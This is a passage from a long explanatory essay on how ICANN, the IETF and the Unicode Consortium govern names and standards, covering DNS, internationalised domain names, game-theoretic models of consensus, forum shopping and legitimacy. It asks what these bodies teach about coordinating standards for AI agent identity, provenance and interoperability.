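# What multistakeholder internet naming governance teaches about coordinating AI technical standards

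## Names, standards and the three bodies that coordinate them

Internet naming governance means deciding who may use which names, numbers and character codes on the internet, and keeping records so that everyone's software reads them the same way. Three private bodies do most of this work. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes protocols, the technical rules by which computers exchange data. The Unicode Consortium gives each written character a number. No treaty set up any of them. The arrangement is usually called multistakeholder governance, meaning rule-making in which companies, engineers, civil society, users and governments all take part and no government has the final say. The mix of participants varies considerably between the three bodies.

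Engineers and companies are writing standards for AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to take actions for a person or organisation, such as calling services or buying goods. Others are writing standards for showing where a picture or text came from. Many of them follow the example of the internet bodies, and some work inside those bodies. Whether that approach suits AI standards depends on what it was developed to do, which was mostly to prevent the same name from being used for different things.

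### Why some names must be unique

An identifier is a name or number that must point to only one thing. Domain names are identifiers, as are IP addresses, which the network uses to find particular machines, and the codes that stand for letters in a text file. Many names need to be unique only within a small group. Thousands of offices have a printer named "printer2", which causes no trouble because nobody outside each office needs to reach its printer. A name on the public internet must be unique everywhere, because anyone may copy it into an email, a poster or a program, and the next reader cannot ask which "printer2" the writer meant.

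The Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000) is the classic statement of the case for a single list of top-level names. The board, a committee that oversees the overall design of internet protocols, was responding to proposals for several competing lists. With two lists in use, customers of different internet providers could click the same link and arrive at different sites. Their software would not detect the conflict, because the protocol has no way to compare conflicting answers and a program accepts the first matching record it receives as valid. The board also considered a compromise in which two authorities share one domain, one assigning names with an odd number of characters and the other names with an even number. That would work, but only because both had agreed on the rule beforehand, so the two would in effect be maintaining a single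 list.

The board called the need for one maintainer per domain "a technical requirement, not a policy choice". It is right that somebody has to keep the list at the top, but that leaves open who should keep it and who may overrule them. Many of the disputes about internet naming have been over those questions.

### How the domain name system finds an address

The domain name system (DNS) is the directory that turns names into IP addresses. It is split across many computers. The names form a hierarchy, which software reads from right to left, and each part has one manager. The root zone, at the top, lists all top-level domains (TLDs), the last parts of names, such as .org or .in. It records who runs each TLD but doesn't list individual websites. According to IANA's *Root Zone Management*, the staff of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority assign a manager to each TLD, record the technical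 data for reaching that manager's servers, and publish the result.

Suppose someone types shop.in into a browser. The browser sends the name to a resolver, a program that the user's internet provider usually runs. If the resolver has no recent record of anything ending in .in, it queries a root server, which returns the addresses of the servers responsible for .in. IANA's *Delegation Record for .IN* lists six of these, from ns1.registry.in to ns6.registry.in. The resolver sends the full name to one of the six and gets back the addresses of the servers that the shop's owner uses. It then queries one of those for the website's IP address, passes the address to the browser, and keeps a copy for a while to answer later requests.

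The registry is the company that runs a TLD and its database, which for .in is the National Internet Exchange of India (NIXI). The registrant is the person or firm that holds shop.in. Most registrants buy from a registrar, a retailer that passes the order to the registry.

A resolver needs the addresses of the root servers before it can query them, so those addresses come with its software or settings. The Internet Architecture Board pointed out that many sites leave this information unchanged for years, and that a resolver with a partly outdated list cannot easily distinguish a real root server from a false one. It therefore advised changing the top of the system as seldom as possible. The arrangement also matters politically, because each resolver operator in effect chooses which root to trust. ICANN's root has authority because nearly all of them choose it.

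### One Indian ending, three bodies

The DNS developed around ASCII, an American character code that covers unaccented Latin letters, digits and some punctuation. Someone who wants to type an address in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, depends on all three bodies, as with addresses that end in .भारत ("Bharat", meaning India).

The Unicode Consortium assigns a number to each character. In its code, the word is a sequence of four numbers, which programmers write in base sixteen as 092D, 093E, 0930 and 0924. They stand for the consonant bha, a sign that changes its vowel to a long a, and the consonants ra and ta. A phone in Delhi and a server in Dublin can exchange the word because both use the same numbers for it. The shapes on the screen depend on the font.

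Those numbers then have to pass through a system made for ASCII, and this is the IETF's part. Klensin (2010), in *Internationalized Domain Names in Applications (IDNA)*, set out a procedure that leaves the DNS itself alone. All the work happens in the browser or mail program:

- The program puts the typed text into a standard Unicode form, since different sequences of codes can sometimes produce the same visible word.
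- It tests the characters. The standard forbids some of them outright and permits others only in certain contexts. A name may not begin with a combining mark, so the vowel sign 093E could not come first.
- An algorithm, Punycode, rewrites the word in ASCII letters and digits, and the program adds "xn--" at the front. भारत becomes xn--h2brj9c.

The conversion loses nothing, so software can turn the ASCII form back into Devanagari for display. Root servers and resolvers handle xn--h2brj9c like any other name. The DNS therefore needed no upgrade, but the makers of browsers, mail programs and web forms each had to add the conversion to their own products.

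ICANN then had to decide who would run the ending. IANA's *Delegation of the seven top-level domains representing India in various languages* gives the staff's account of the process. NIXI first held workshops around India, which drew about 800 people. In May 2010 an application was made to have seven words, each in a different script, recognised as names for the country. On 1 September a technical panel found that they posed no threat to the stability of the DNS and little risk of confusing users. ICANN's staff then checked that NIXI was based in India, that it was competent to run the servers and that the local internet community supported it. Letters of support came from the ISP Association of India, the Delhi chapter of the Internet Society and the Cyber Café Association of India, among others. NIXI had no explicit declaration of support from the Indian government, but it could point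 to public statements, and the government chairs NIXI.

All this seems to have been fairly routine. The staff report contains a stray sentence about a name for the Republic of Korea, which suggests that its writers were working from a template. ICANN's *Approval of Delegation of the seven top-level domains representing India* (2011) shows that the board approved the delegation on 25 January 2011.

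Names under the approved Devanagari ending were not yet on sale in August 2014, when NIXI's chief executive said it would launch in the near future, according to CircleID's *First World Domain Day Conference Concludes in India* (2014). He expected it to serve Hindi and seven other languages, including Marathi and Nepali. India later asked for eight more endings. By then ICANN had moved the checking of requests to an affiliate, and in its June 2017 resolution ICANN's board reviewed only whether the affiliate had followed the proper procedures (ICANN, 2017).

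### The IETF, the Unicode Consortium and ICANN

The IETF first met in San Diego on 16 January 1986, with twenty-one people attending, all with some tie to the US government (The Register, *Happy 30th birthday, IETF*, 2016). On its fortieth anniversary, the IETF (2026) counted nearly 8,000 participants in more than 100 working groups. They write protocol standards, which the IETF publishes free in a numbered series called the Requests for Comments (RFCs). The IETF has no formal membership. People join a mailing list or come to a meeting, and they speak for themselves, though an employer often pays for the trip. They settle questions by rough consensus, which means a group must address every objection but need not satisfy every objector. Meeting fees and sponsors cover part of the IETF's costs. Much of the rest of the money comes from the Internet Society, a non-profit whose income comes largely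 from the .org domain.

Unicode began among computer makers, which in the 1980s used incompatible codes for text, so a file from one system could turn to gibberish on another. The Unicode Consortium's *Chronology of Unicode Version 1.0* dates the first talks between engineers at Xerox and Apple to 1987. Joe Becker of Xerox coined the name that December, from "unique, universal, and uniform character encoding". Sun, Adobe, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and IBM sent people to later meetings, and the group incorporated in California on 3 January 1991. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was preparing a rival code. After its draft failed in a ballot in June 1991, the two sides merged their character sets, which avoided having two competing standards.

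The Unicode Consortium relies on membership fees and donations, as its *Donating to Unicode* explains, and it is small, with revenue of $924,000 in 2023 according to ProPublica's *Unicode Inc*. All eight full members in the consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188* (2026) are companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, while India's ministry of electronics and information technology is a supporting member. Version 18.0 of the standard brought the total to 172,808 characters. According to the consortium's blog announcement of that version (2026), monetary authorities had approved new signs for the Maldivian rufiyaa, the UAE dirham and the Omani rial more than a year earlier, but people had trouble using them because the signs had no standard code.

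ICANN took over a job that Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, had largely done himself. From 1972 he kept the lists of assigned numbers for the internet and its forerunner, the ARPANET, with money from US government research contracts. The job grew into the IANA functions, which consist of keeping the central records of the root zone, IP address blocks and protocol numbers. By the late 1990s domain names were worth a great deal of money, and the government wanted a private organisation to take charge. ICANN incorporated in California in September 1998, and Postel died a few weeks later. ICANN coordinates the root zone and makes policy for general endings such as .com, while countries mostly set their own rules for endings such as .in. Registries and registrars pay ICANN fees, which ultimately come from registrants.

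Public Technical Identifiers, an ICANN affiliate, has performed the IANA functions since US oversight ended on 1 October 2016. According to its *Form 990* (2026), the affiliate gets all its money from ICANN and spent only about $7.1 million on the work in its 2025 financial year.

The main dates up to December 2026 are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1972 | Jon Postel offers to hand out standard numbers for the ARPANET |
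| 1983 | Paul Mockapetris publishes the first design of the DNS |
| January 1986 | The IETF holds its first meeting |
| May 1989 | IANA registers .in |
| January 1991 | The Unicode Consortium incorporates |
| September 1998 | ICANN incorporates |
| August 2010 | The IETF publishes its current standard for names in non-Latin scripts |
| January 2011 | ICANN's board approves .भारत and six other Indian endings |
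| October 2016 | US government oversight of the IANA functions ends |
| September 2026 | The Unicode Consortium releases version 18.0 |
| October 2026 | ICANN reveals the applications for a new round of endings |

AI companies were prominent in the October list of applications for new top-level domains. *How internet domain addresses are controlled* (Coleman, 2026) reported 1,615 applications from 481 applicants in the first application round for more than a decade. Ten companies, including OpenAI and Meta, applied for .agent.

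### Three problems for AI standards

A new domain ending would not by itself tell anyone who is behind an agent. Suppose an agent makes forty bookings at a small hotel overnight and cancels them all in the morning. The hotel's records show an IP address that belongs to a large cloud company, and any of the company's customers could have been using it. The agent supplied a name, but anybody could have typed it. The hotel has no one to bill or complain to, because the bookings came without an agent identity, a checkable statement of which agent is acting and who answers for it.

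Pictures lose their history in a more ordinary way when people take screenshots of them. Suppose a news photographer's camera attaches a signed record of time and place to a photograph of a flood. Someone posts a screenshot of it, which copies only the visible image, so the record stays with the original file. A week later, people are sharing the picture as proof of a different flood in another country, and those who suspect that an AI model made it have no way to check. They need provenance, which is checkable information about where a piece of content came from and how it was made or altered.

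The remaining problem is interoperability, the ability of agents and tools from different makers to work together without custom code for each pair. *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a personal opinion piece on the IETF's website, gives the example of a traveller's chatbot that finds a restaurant in Shenzhen and then has to book a table through a reservation company's agent. The chatbot must discover that this agent exists and how to reach it, pass on enough of the traveller's credentials to make the booking, preferably no more, and get the traveller's consent if there is a charge. If the two makers chose different message formats, the booking fails at the first exchange. Programmers could write a custom connection for these two agents, but connecting every pair among a hundred makers would take 4,950 such connections. With a common protocol, each maker writes only one.

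Some of these problems are closer than others to the internet bodies' work. Agent identity resembles domain naming, and the IETF routinely works on interoperability. Provenance is less similar, because a photograph can carry a trustworthy history without a unique name in a central list.

### How to judge whether a lesson transfers

Advice to copy the internet is common. In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, a post for Communications of the ACM, Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vinton Cerf of Google name seven principles that they think made the internet succeed. They want an "IETF for AI", with neutral registries for shared resources such as model identifiers and agent IDs. Cerf helped design the internet's basic protocols, and his view of what worked deserves respect. But they go from the internet's success to the recommendation without asking what made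 neutral registries possible, or whether the same conditions exist for AI.

A more careful method is to work out which conditions each feature needed and check whether they hold in the new case. If they do, the feature transfers. The single root, for example, needed two conditions: a public in which strangers everywhere must read a name the same way, and software that cannot choose between rival lists. An agent that works only inside one company does not meet the first condition, and the Internet Architecture Board itself accepted that private networks may keep private names. An agent that buys from strangers does meet it, but its owner probably already has a domain name, and a name under that domain would be unique without a new central list. The existence of a root zone for the internet is therefore not enough reason to create one for agents.

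The conditions for agreement are hard to find, but comparing the three bodies helps. Everyone at the IETF's first meeting had ties to the same government, which may have made agreement easier. Such ties cannot be a general requirement, though, since the engineers who started Unicode worked for competing firms and still settled on one code. Those firms shared a problem, because incompatible text was a nuisance to all of them.

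All three bodies survived, so any of their habits can seem to be the cause of their success unless we also consider failures. Tatipamula and Cerf mention OSI, a set of network protocols from ISO that lost to the internet's own. ISO's committees also sought consensus, so consensus alone cannot explain why the IETF's protocols won.

Some conditions are easy to miss because they concern what a body does not do. ICANN defines DNS abuse narrowly so that it does not have to judge what websites contain. ICANN's participants continue to disagree about this, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. Some think the narrow definition leaves scammers too much room, while others fear that a wider one would lead to censorship and drag a technical body into politics. A register of who is responsible for which AI agent could probably stay within similar limits. This will be harder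 with provenance labels, because many people will take a label as a verdict on whether the picture is true.

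## What theory predicts about setting standards by consensus

Rivals sometimes agree on a standard, as the computer makers behind Unicode did, and sometimes fight until one of them loses. Economists treat this choice as a game, a situation in which each side's best move depends on what the other does. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes the basic version, in which two firms would both gain from using the same standard but each prefers a different one.

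### Two firms and two formats

Suppose one firm makes shopping agents and another makes software for online shops. Each has its own message format and must decide which format to build into its next product. If they choose the same format, their products work together. The owner of that format earns 3, and the other firm earns 2 because it has to rewrite its code. If they choose different formats, both earn 0. In each cell below, the agent firm's earnings come first.

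| | Shop firm uses the agent firm's format | Shop firm uses its own format |
|---|---|---|
| Agent firm uses its own format | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Agent firm uses the shop firm's format | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Either match is stable, since neither firm would gain by switching alone, but nothing in the game favours one match over the other. If the firms choose at the same time without talking, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is one in which each chooses at random. If q is the chance that the shop firm sticks to its own format, the agent firm expects 3(1 − q) from sticking to its own and 2q from switching. It will choose at random only if these are equal, which means q is 0.6. The same reasoning applies to the shop firm.

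They match on the agent firm's format with probability 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and on the shop firm's format equally often, so they match 48 percent of the time. Each firm expects to earn only 1.2, less than the 2 it would get from a match on its rival's format. The chance of a match depends on the payoffs. If owning the winning format were worth 6, each firm would stick to its own three times in four, and they would match only 37.5 percent of the time.

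A first mover removes the uncertainty. If the agent firm ships a product that it cannot change, the shop firm can follow and earn 2 or refuse and earn nothing, so it follows. But both firms would rather lead, and if both ship in the same week, they are stuck with a mismatch.

A committee lets the two firms talk before either commits. Suppose that at each meeting a firm either insists on its format or gives way. If both give way, they toss a coin. If both insist, they meet again, and the delay makes an agreement worth a tenth less. Giving way is worth 2q + 2.5(1 − q), where q is now the chance that the other firm insists. Insisting is worth 3(1 − q) + 0.9qV, where V is what a firm expects at the start of a meeting. In equilibrium both expressions equal V, which makes q about 0.81. Two meetings in three end in deadlock, but the firms eventually agree, after an average of three meetings, and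 each firm's expected payoff is about 2.1 instead of 1.2. If the winner's payoff is 6 instead of 3, the average rises to ten meetings.

### Committees against markets

Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared this kind of negotiation with a market in which firms make irrevocable choices without talking. In their model, the committee was slower but more likely to reach a common standard, and it did better overall even after they accounted for the value of speed. When both firms hold out for their own standard, a committee loses time, but a market can be left permanently with two incompatible products.

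Farrell and Saloner also examined a mixed system, in which firms negotiate but either may go ahead alone. It produced better results than the pure committee. Much internet standard-setting works this way, since a company can ship a product while an IETF working group is still arguing.

Delay can also improve the standard that is chosen. In a model by Farrell and Simcoe (2009), each side privately knows how good its proposal is, and holding out helps to select the better one. Sometimes the gain in quality doesn't justify the delay, and tossing a coin at the start would be better. A neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on both methods, even without knowing which proposal is better. So can rules that reduce what each side gains from winning, such as limits on patent royalties. Simcoe found that delays at the IETF grew as the internet became commercial, which fits the theory.

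Firms can also avoid the choice by using converters, programs that translate between formats. Suppose a converter makes a mismatch worth 1 to each firm instead of 0. In the original game without talks, each firm then sticks to its own format two-thirds of the time. They match less often, 44 percent of the time, but each firm's expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.67. If AI models make translation code easy to write, firms will have less reason to agree on one agent protocol than network equipment makers had to agree on a standard.

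### Shopping for a friendly body

*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) points out that the committee in Farrell and Saloner's model has no rules about voting or patents, so one committee would be as good as another. Real standards bodies have different rules, and a company can take its proposal to the one most likely to approve it, a practice known as forum shopping.

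*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) treats a standard-setting body as a certifier. The sponsor of a proposal chooses a body and may offer concessions to users, such as free use of its patents. The body studies the proposal and endorses or rejects it. Users cannot judge the proposal's quality, so they rely on the concessions, the body's reputation and what they already know about the proposal. A tough body is more likely to reject the proposal, but its approval persuades more users.

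To see how a sponsor would choose, suppose a proposal's value to users is its known score plus its hidden quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10. Users adopt the proposal if they expect its value to be at least zero.

- With a known score of −2, a lenient body will do. If it rejects only proposals with a hidden quality below −6, those it approves average 2, which is just enough. The sponsor has an 80 percent chance of approval.
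- With a known score of −6, the sponsor needs a body that rejects everything below 2, and its chance falls to 40 percent.
- If the second sponsor offers concessions worth 2 points, it can use a body that rejects everything below −2. Its chance rises to 60 percent.

Sponsors therefore look for the body that is friendliest to them and that users will still believe. Sponsors with attractive proposals take them to friendlier bodies and make fewer concessions. A sponsor can find a body that suits it when many compete, but when there are only a few, each can dictate terms, and the link between friendliness and concessions weakens.

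Chiao and colleagues tested this on nearly 60 standards bodies, most of them in computing, electronics and telecommunications. They scored each body's friendliness to sponsors from 0 to 4, giving points for features such as an all-corporate membership and majority voting, and separately scored the concessions it required. The correlation was −0.53, so friendlier bodies tended to require fewer concessions, and the relationship was stronger where a body had many competitors. This is decent support for the model, though the scores are crude. A body gained a point for being founded after 1995, and its written rules don't show which proposals companies took elsewhere.

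Competition between standards bodies can be useful. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) describe how Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, grew tired of the IETF's slow pace and "endless philosophical rat holes". He and several browser developers founded the World Wide Web Consortium, which standardised the web quickly. But Farrell and Simcoe point to the rival camps behind the Blu-ray and HD-DVD video discs, which each set up their own forum and then competed in the market. Separate bodies do least harm when users want variety and converters between standards are cheap. Several bodies now want to host protocols for AI agents, so the choice between one body and several arises there too.

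### Who has the right to decide

A standard may also affect people who had no part in choosing it. They may question the legitimacy of the body that set it, meaning whether those affected believe it has the right to decide. Political scientists developed much of the theory of legitimacy for the European Union. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from who takes part, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. According to Moravcsik and Sangiovanni's *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, he thought the EU's legitimacy rested on output, and he noted that democracies already delegate central banking and technical administration. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) added "throughput", the quality of the procedure between input and output, including whether it is open and accountable.

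The IETF can claim all three kinds of legitimacy because its mailing lists are open, it decides by rough consensus, and its protocols work. People easily overlook ICANN's output because they notice the root zone only when something breaks. Each kind of legitimacy has limits. Good average results do not justify serious harm to one group. A dishonest procedure can discredit a good result, but following a careful procedure does not make a bad result acceptable.

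Those who take part may also be unrepresentative of those affected. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule costs a million domain holders a dollar each and earns five companies $100,000 each. The holders lose twice what the companies gain, but no holder has much reason to fly to a meeting to save a dollar. Esther Dyson, who chaired ICANN from 1998 to 2000, saw something similar in its advisory body for ordinary users, which had trouble interesting people because domain names were hardly a key part of their lives.

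George Stigler's 1971 paper on regulation, which gave rise to the theory of capture, applied similar reasoning to government agencies. Capture means control of a body's decisions by a narrow interest, against the body's purpose. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that large companies employ people who work only on standards, while charities struggle to find the time and money, but they reply that business is rarely united because chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things. These differences may stop one company from dominating, but they do not help users when all the companies want the same thing.

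Calling a body multistakeholder does not show how far it is captured. Mueller and Yoo use a definition from Mark Raymond and Laura DeNardis that requires only that two or more classes of actors share authority over a public issue. If the classes are states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society, eleven combinations qualify, including firms and governments without users. DeNardis and Raymond warned that people often treat the multistakeholder model as a value in itself. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, complained that processes that were not particularly open had taken over the label.

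### Three positions on AI

Mueller and Yoo want AI to be governed largely through voluntary consensus standards. They call this a second-best solution. The best would be democratic, expert, fast and cheap to enforce, but no real institution is all of these, so they compare private standards with regulation as it actually works. They cite the EU's AI Act, which officials spent over a year drafting on the assumption that each AI system would have a single use, and then had to rework when ChatGPT appeared. They argue that the people who build such systems would be less likely to be taken by surprise.

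The main difficulty is that compliance is voluntary. A firm that abandons a shared message format mostly hurts itself, so the format needs little policing, but a firm that skips an expensive bias test saves money while other people bear the harm. Mueller and Yoo reply that lawsuits, bad publicity and the threat of regulation would push firms to comply. Lawsuits do put pressure on firms, because discrimination and negligence law already apply to AI. The threat of regulation is less convincing, because Mueller and Yoo also cite hostility to federal agencies in the United States as a reason to rely on private standards, and firms have less reason to fear weakened agencies.

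They concede that AI needs less global uniformity than the internet. In the comments on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Mark Datysgeld drew a hopeful conclusion from a similar point, arguing that the single DNS root makes capture feasible, whereas people can copy and retrain open AI models and run them elsewhere. This is a good argument about models but may not hold for agent identity. If most shops refused agents not listed in one register, whoever ran it would have considerable power.

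Dyson calls her view of ICANN as a model for AI "complicated". She thinks ICANN provides useful infrastructure but does little regulating, because it leaves most rules about who may hold a name to the registries. She would keep the infrastructure and have a registry add strict rules for agents, preferably including liability insurance. She advises the Agent Community Foundation, which is bidding to run .agent, so she is not a neutral observer, though she says she is not doing it for money.

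A dishonest agent's owner can avoid .agent by using another domain ending. Dyson accepts that no single scheme will solve the problem, but hopes .agent would show which owners had accepted checks and liability. That could work if customers or shops come to expect the ending. Otherwise, honest owners would pay for insurance and get little in return.

Others look to governmental bodies. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) collects case studies of organisations such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Microsoft, which would itself have to follow the rules, proposes combining industry standards, national regulation and international governance. It wants governments to cooperate on the most serious risks, such as AI that speeds up the development of biological weapons.

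Mueller and Yoo object that intergovernmental bodies are slow and lack technical knowledge, and that great powers have failed to agree even on privacy and data flows. The counterargument is that a voluntary standard cannot bind a developer who ignores it, and for some risks a single developer is enough to cause the harm. That argument is weak for message formats. The OSI protocols failed even though many governments backed them. Gleckman, in *Multistakeholderism*, criticizes the multistakeholder model as a way for corporations and their partners to try to govern the world. Stigler's work shows that companies can capture public agencies too.

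### Predictions to test

Most of these theories are too simple to yield precise forecasts, but they do suggest what the records of standards bodies should contain:

- **Delay:** Groups should take longer to agree when more money depends on whose proposal wins. If commercially important standards pass as quickly as obscure ones, the bargaining models are missing something.
- **Adoption:** Companies should adopt standards quickly when they benefit themselves. Adoption should be slower when one company pays and others benefit, as may happen with software that accepts names in every script or preserves a picture's provenance.
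- **Choice of body:** Sponsors of popular agent protocols should choose friendly bodies and concede little. Sponsors of weaker ones should accept tougher review or give more away.
- **Participation:** Companies with a direct financial interest should attend more regularly than users, even where anyone may join. If travel grants and remote meetings close the gap, cost was the main obstacle. If they don't, Olson's explanation looks stronger.
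- **Trust:** If results matter most, people who never take part should still trust a body whose system works. If procedure matters more, trust should fall after decisions that people think were unfair, even when the system keeps running.
- **Conflict:** Bodies that control something everyone needs should attract more lawsuits and lobbying than bodies whose standards people can ignore. ICANN should therefore have more trouble than the IETF.

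## How the IETF, the Unicode Consortium and ICANN make decisions

All three bodies publish their rules, so anyone can find out who may propose a standard, who approves it and where to complain. The rules are better evidence of formal powers than of how people use them, and participants in both the IETF and ICANN have complained that the two differ.

### From an idea to an IETF working group

The IETF wrote its basic rules in 1996 and has amended them several times. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) is a draft that merges the amendments into a single text. It was still in its working group's final round of comments in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Bradner, 1998) explains how working groups form and operate.

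Suppose engineers at several travel companies want a standard way for an AI agent to prove that its customer agreed to a booking. They would first approach an area director, who manages one of the IETF's subject areas, such as security. The area directors and the IETF chair form the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves standards. A nominating committee chooses the IESG's members, and the IETF picks that committee's voting members at random from volunteers.

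The area director may let the engineers hold an exploratory session, called a "birds of a feather" (BOF) session. They normally get one and never more than two. The director wants to know if the goals are clear and achievable, and if enough people will do the work. Bradner suggested four or five people in management roles and one or two dozen others who attend and write. Interest must extend beyond a single vendor. The director also considers whether IETF participants could influence the technology, or whether a company only wants them to "bless" something it has already finished.

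If the session goes well, the engineers and the area director negotiate a working group charter, which defines what the group may and may not work on. Bradner called it a contract between the group and the IETF, with specific products and dates. The IESG announces the proposed charter publicly and alerts other standards bodies. After at least a week, it can approve the charter, ask for changes or reject it. Once the group is running, its chair can turn away contributions that fall outside the charter.

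Some working groups have very narrow charters. The IETF chartered Domain Connect on 30 September 2025 to standardise a single existing industry specification, according to the Internet Society's *New Working Groups*. The specification lets a company that builds websites set up a customer's DNS records directly, so the customer doesn't have to copy them between two firms' web pages. Under Salz and Bradner's text, the IETF can accept an outside specification like this if its developer gives the IETF control over later changes. A company that brings its agent protocol to the IETF must therefore accept that others, including its competitors, may rewrite it.

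The group does most of its work on its public mailing list. If people at a meeting decide something that had not been discussed on the list, they must take it back there so that those who could not travel can object. The group publishes its minutes and archives its messages. Small design teams may meet in private, but the whole group can reject or change what they produce.

### What counts as rough consensus

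In 1992 the computer scientist Dave Clark told an IETF meeting that its participants rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282), Resnick (2014) tried to explain what rough consensus requires.

Resnick gives the example of a chair who asks whether everyone is happy with format A. Several people object. The chair asks about format B, and even more people object, so the group seems stuck. Resnick thinks the chair should instead ask who cannot live with format A, and why. Some people will turn out merely to prefer something else, and they can accept A without further argument. Others may have found a real flaw, which the group then has to deal with.

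The group can deal with a flaw by changing the design or by deciding, for reasons it can state, that the flaw is worth accepting. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the objector is still unhappy. If the objector has given up from exhaustion, the objection still needs an answer. Resnick is harsher about horse-trading, in which two people each drop an objection to the other's proposal, because it leaves the group with two unsolved problems instead of one.

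Two of his examples show how far this is from voting:

- A hundred people support a protocol and five object that it will congest the network. Nobody answers them. There is no consensus, however many people say that the document is ready.
- Five experts agree on a well-tested algorithm, and a sixth wants a more elegant one that suits his company's hardware. The group explains why it prefers the tested one. He then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to post messages in his support. The chair asks them for new technical information and gets none, so the chair may declare rough consensus for the original choice.

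Humming plays a smaller role in IETF decisions than its fame suggests. At a meeting, a chair may ask supporters of each option to hum, to gauge support without counting heads. Resnick wants chairs to use the hum to decide which objections to discuss first, and complains that some treat it as an anonymous vote.

His method makes it hard for a company to win by sending more people, but it gives the chair considerable power, because the chair must use technical judgement to decide whether an answer is good enough. Resnick concedes that the case of the hundred recruits would be incredibly difficult to sort out on appeal. The method also works better when one option has a technical flaw. Discussion can reveal, for example, that a format would congest the network. But if two companies have equally good formats and each wants its own, as in the bargaining models, there may be no flaw to find and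 discussion may not settle the disagreement.

Not everyone at the IETF accepts Resnick's definition. Bradner's 1998 rules said that the "dominant view" should generally prevail, and that 51 percent was too little for rough consensus while 99 percent was more than enough. That sounds like a large majority, even though Bradner warned against judging consensus by volume or persistence. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objected that an early version of Resnick's text proposed fundamental changes to IETF practice under the guise of explaining it. The final text acknowledges that it departs from the older description and that many current practices do not match its principles. The IETF published it for information only, so it did not replace Bradner's rules. People who recommend "IETF-style consensus" for AI standards should explain whether they mean a very large majority or an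 answer to every objection.

### Approval, appeals and patents

When the travel engineers' working group thinks its document is finished, the chair makes a last call for comments, normally for two weeks. The IESG then holds another last call across the whole IETF for at least two weeks, or at least four if no working group produced the document. Anyone may comment. The IESG reviews the document's technical quality and may approve it or send it back. An approved document becomes an RFC with Proposed Standard status.

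"Running code" matters less at this stage than Clark's slogan suggests. Salz and Bradner state that a Proposed Standard usually needs no implementation, though having one is a strong argument in its favour. The IESG may require one if the document affects the core of the internet. Only promotion to the higher status of Internet Standard, at least six months later, requires two independent, interoperating implementations in widespread use. Companies can adopt a standard before then, as browser makers did with the IETF's 2010 rules for domain names in scripts such as Devanagari, which were published as a Proposed Standard.

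A participant who thinks the group ignored an objection or made a serious technical mistake must first talk to the chair. The complaint can then go to the area director, the IESG and finally the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). It must be raised within two months, but there is no fixed deadline for an answer. According to the IAB's *Appeals* page, the board can annul an IESG decision, which returns the matter to where it stood before, but cannot substitute its own decision. Since February 2026 the IAB (2026) has required each appeal to identify the decision, the grounds and the remedy sought. Only people who claim that the rules themselves are inadequate can appeal further, to the Internet Society's trustees.

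These reviewers are independent of the working group but come from the same community, and they often know the people on both sides. That helps with technical questions, but it may not reassure someone who thinks the whole community is biased.

*Intellectual Property Rights in IETF Technology* (Bradner and Contreras, 2017) sets out the IETF's separate rules for patents. Participants must disclose any patent they or their employers hold that they believe may cover a proposal under discussion. The duty covers patents they personally know of or would be expected to know of from their jobs. They don't have to search for patents, but an employer cannot deliberately keep them ignorant to avoid disclosure. Under the IETF's *Note Well*, a notice to participants, they can either disclose a known patent or stay out of the discussion.

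The IETF does not judge whether a patent is valid. It can ask the owner for a written promise to license the technology, but a refusal does not by itself block the standard. In Lerner and Tirole's model, this amounts to demanding a fairly small concession from the technology's sponsor. The working group learns about the patent in time to choose another design, and the sponsor may still collect royalties if the group goes ahead.

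Nobody has to use the finished standard, and the IETF cannot fine anyone or withdraw a licence for ignoring it. Salz and Bradner describe the internet as running on "voluntary adherence" to open protocols. The travel companies could spend two years on their standard, and a large booking site could still ignore it.

### Buying a vote at the Unicode Consortium

The Unicode Consortium lets outsiders make proposals but sells the votes. Its price list, in the Unicode Consortium's *Membership Levels*, is:

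- Full members pay $50,000 a year for one vote in the technical committees. They also vote for the board.
- Supporting members pay $20,000 for half a vote and have no vote for the board.
- Associate members pay $5,000, individuals $75 and students $35. None of them has a vote.

Non-profit organisations can get discounts on Unicode Consortium membership fees. India's ministry of electronics and information technology, a supporting member, has half as much formal say over the Devanagari script as Apple, a full member. This imbalance looks bad if legitimacy depends on who takes part, but there is a practical case for it. The full members make much of the software that must display the characters, and a code they refuse to support is of little use.

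The Unicode Technical Committee decides what goes into the Unicode Standard. Voting members appoint delegates, and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Technical Group Procedures* let non-voting organisations send delegates too. Individuals may take part in meetings if the chair agrees. McGowan, who described the committee's procedures to the IETF, wrote that meetings are fairly informal, although they nominally follow Robert's Rules of Order, a standard manual for formal meetings. The chair publishes an agenda beforehand, and most items are proposals for new characters, technical reports or changes to how existing characters behave.

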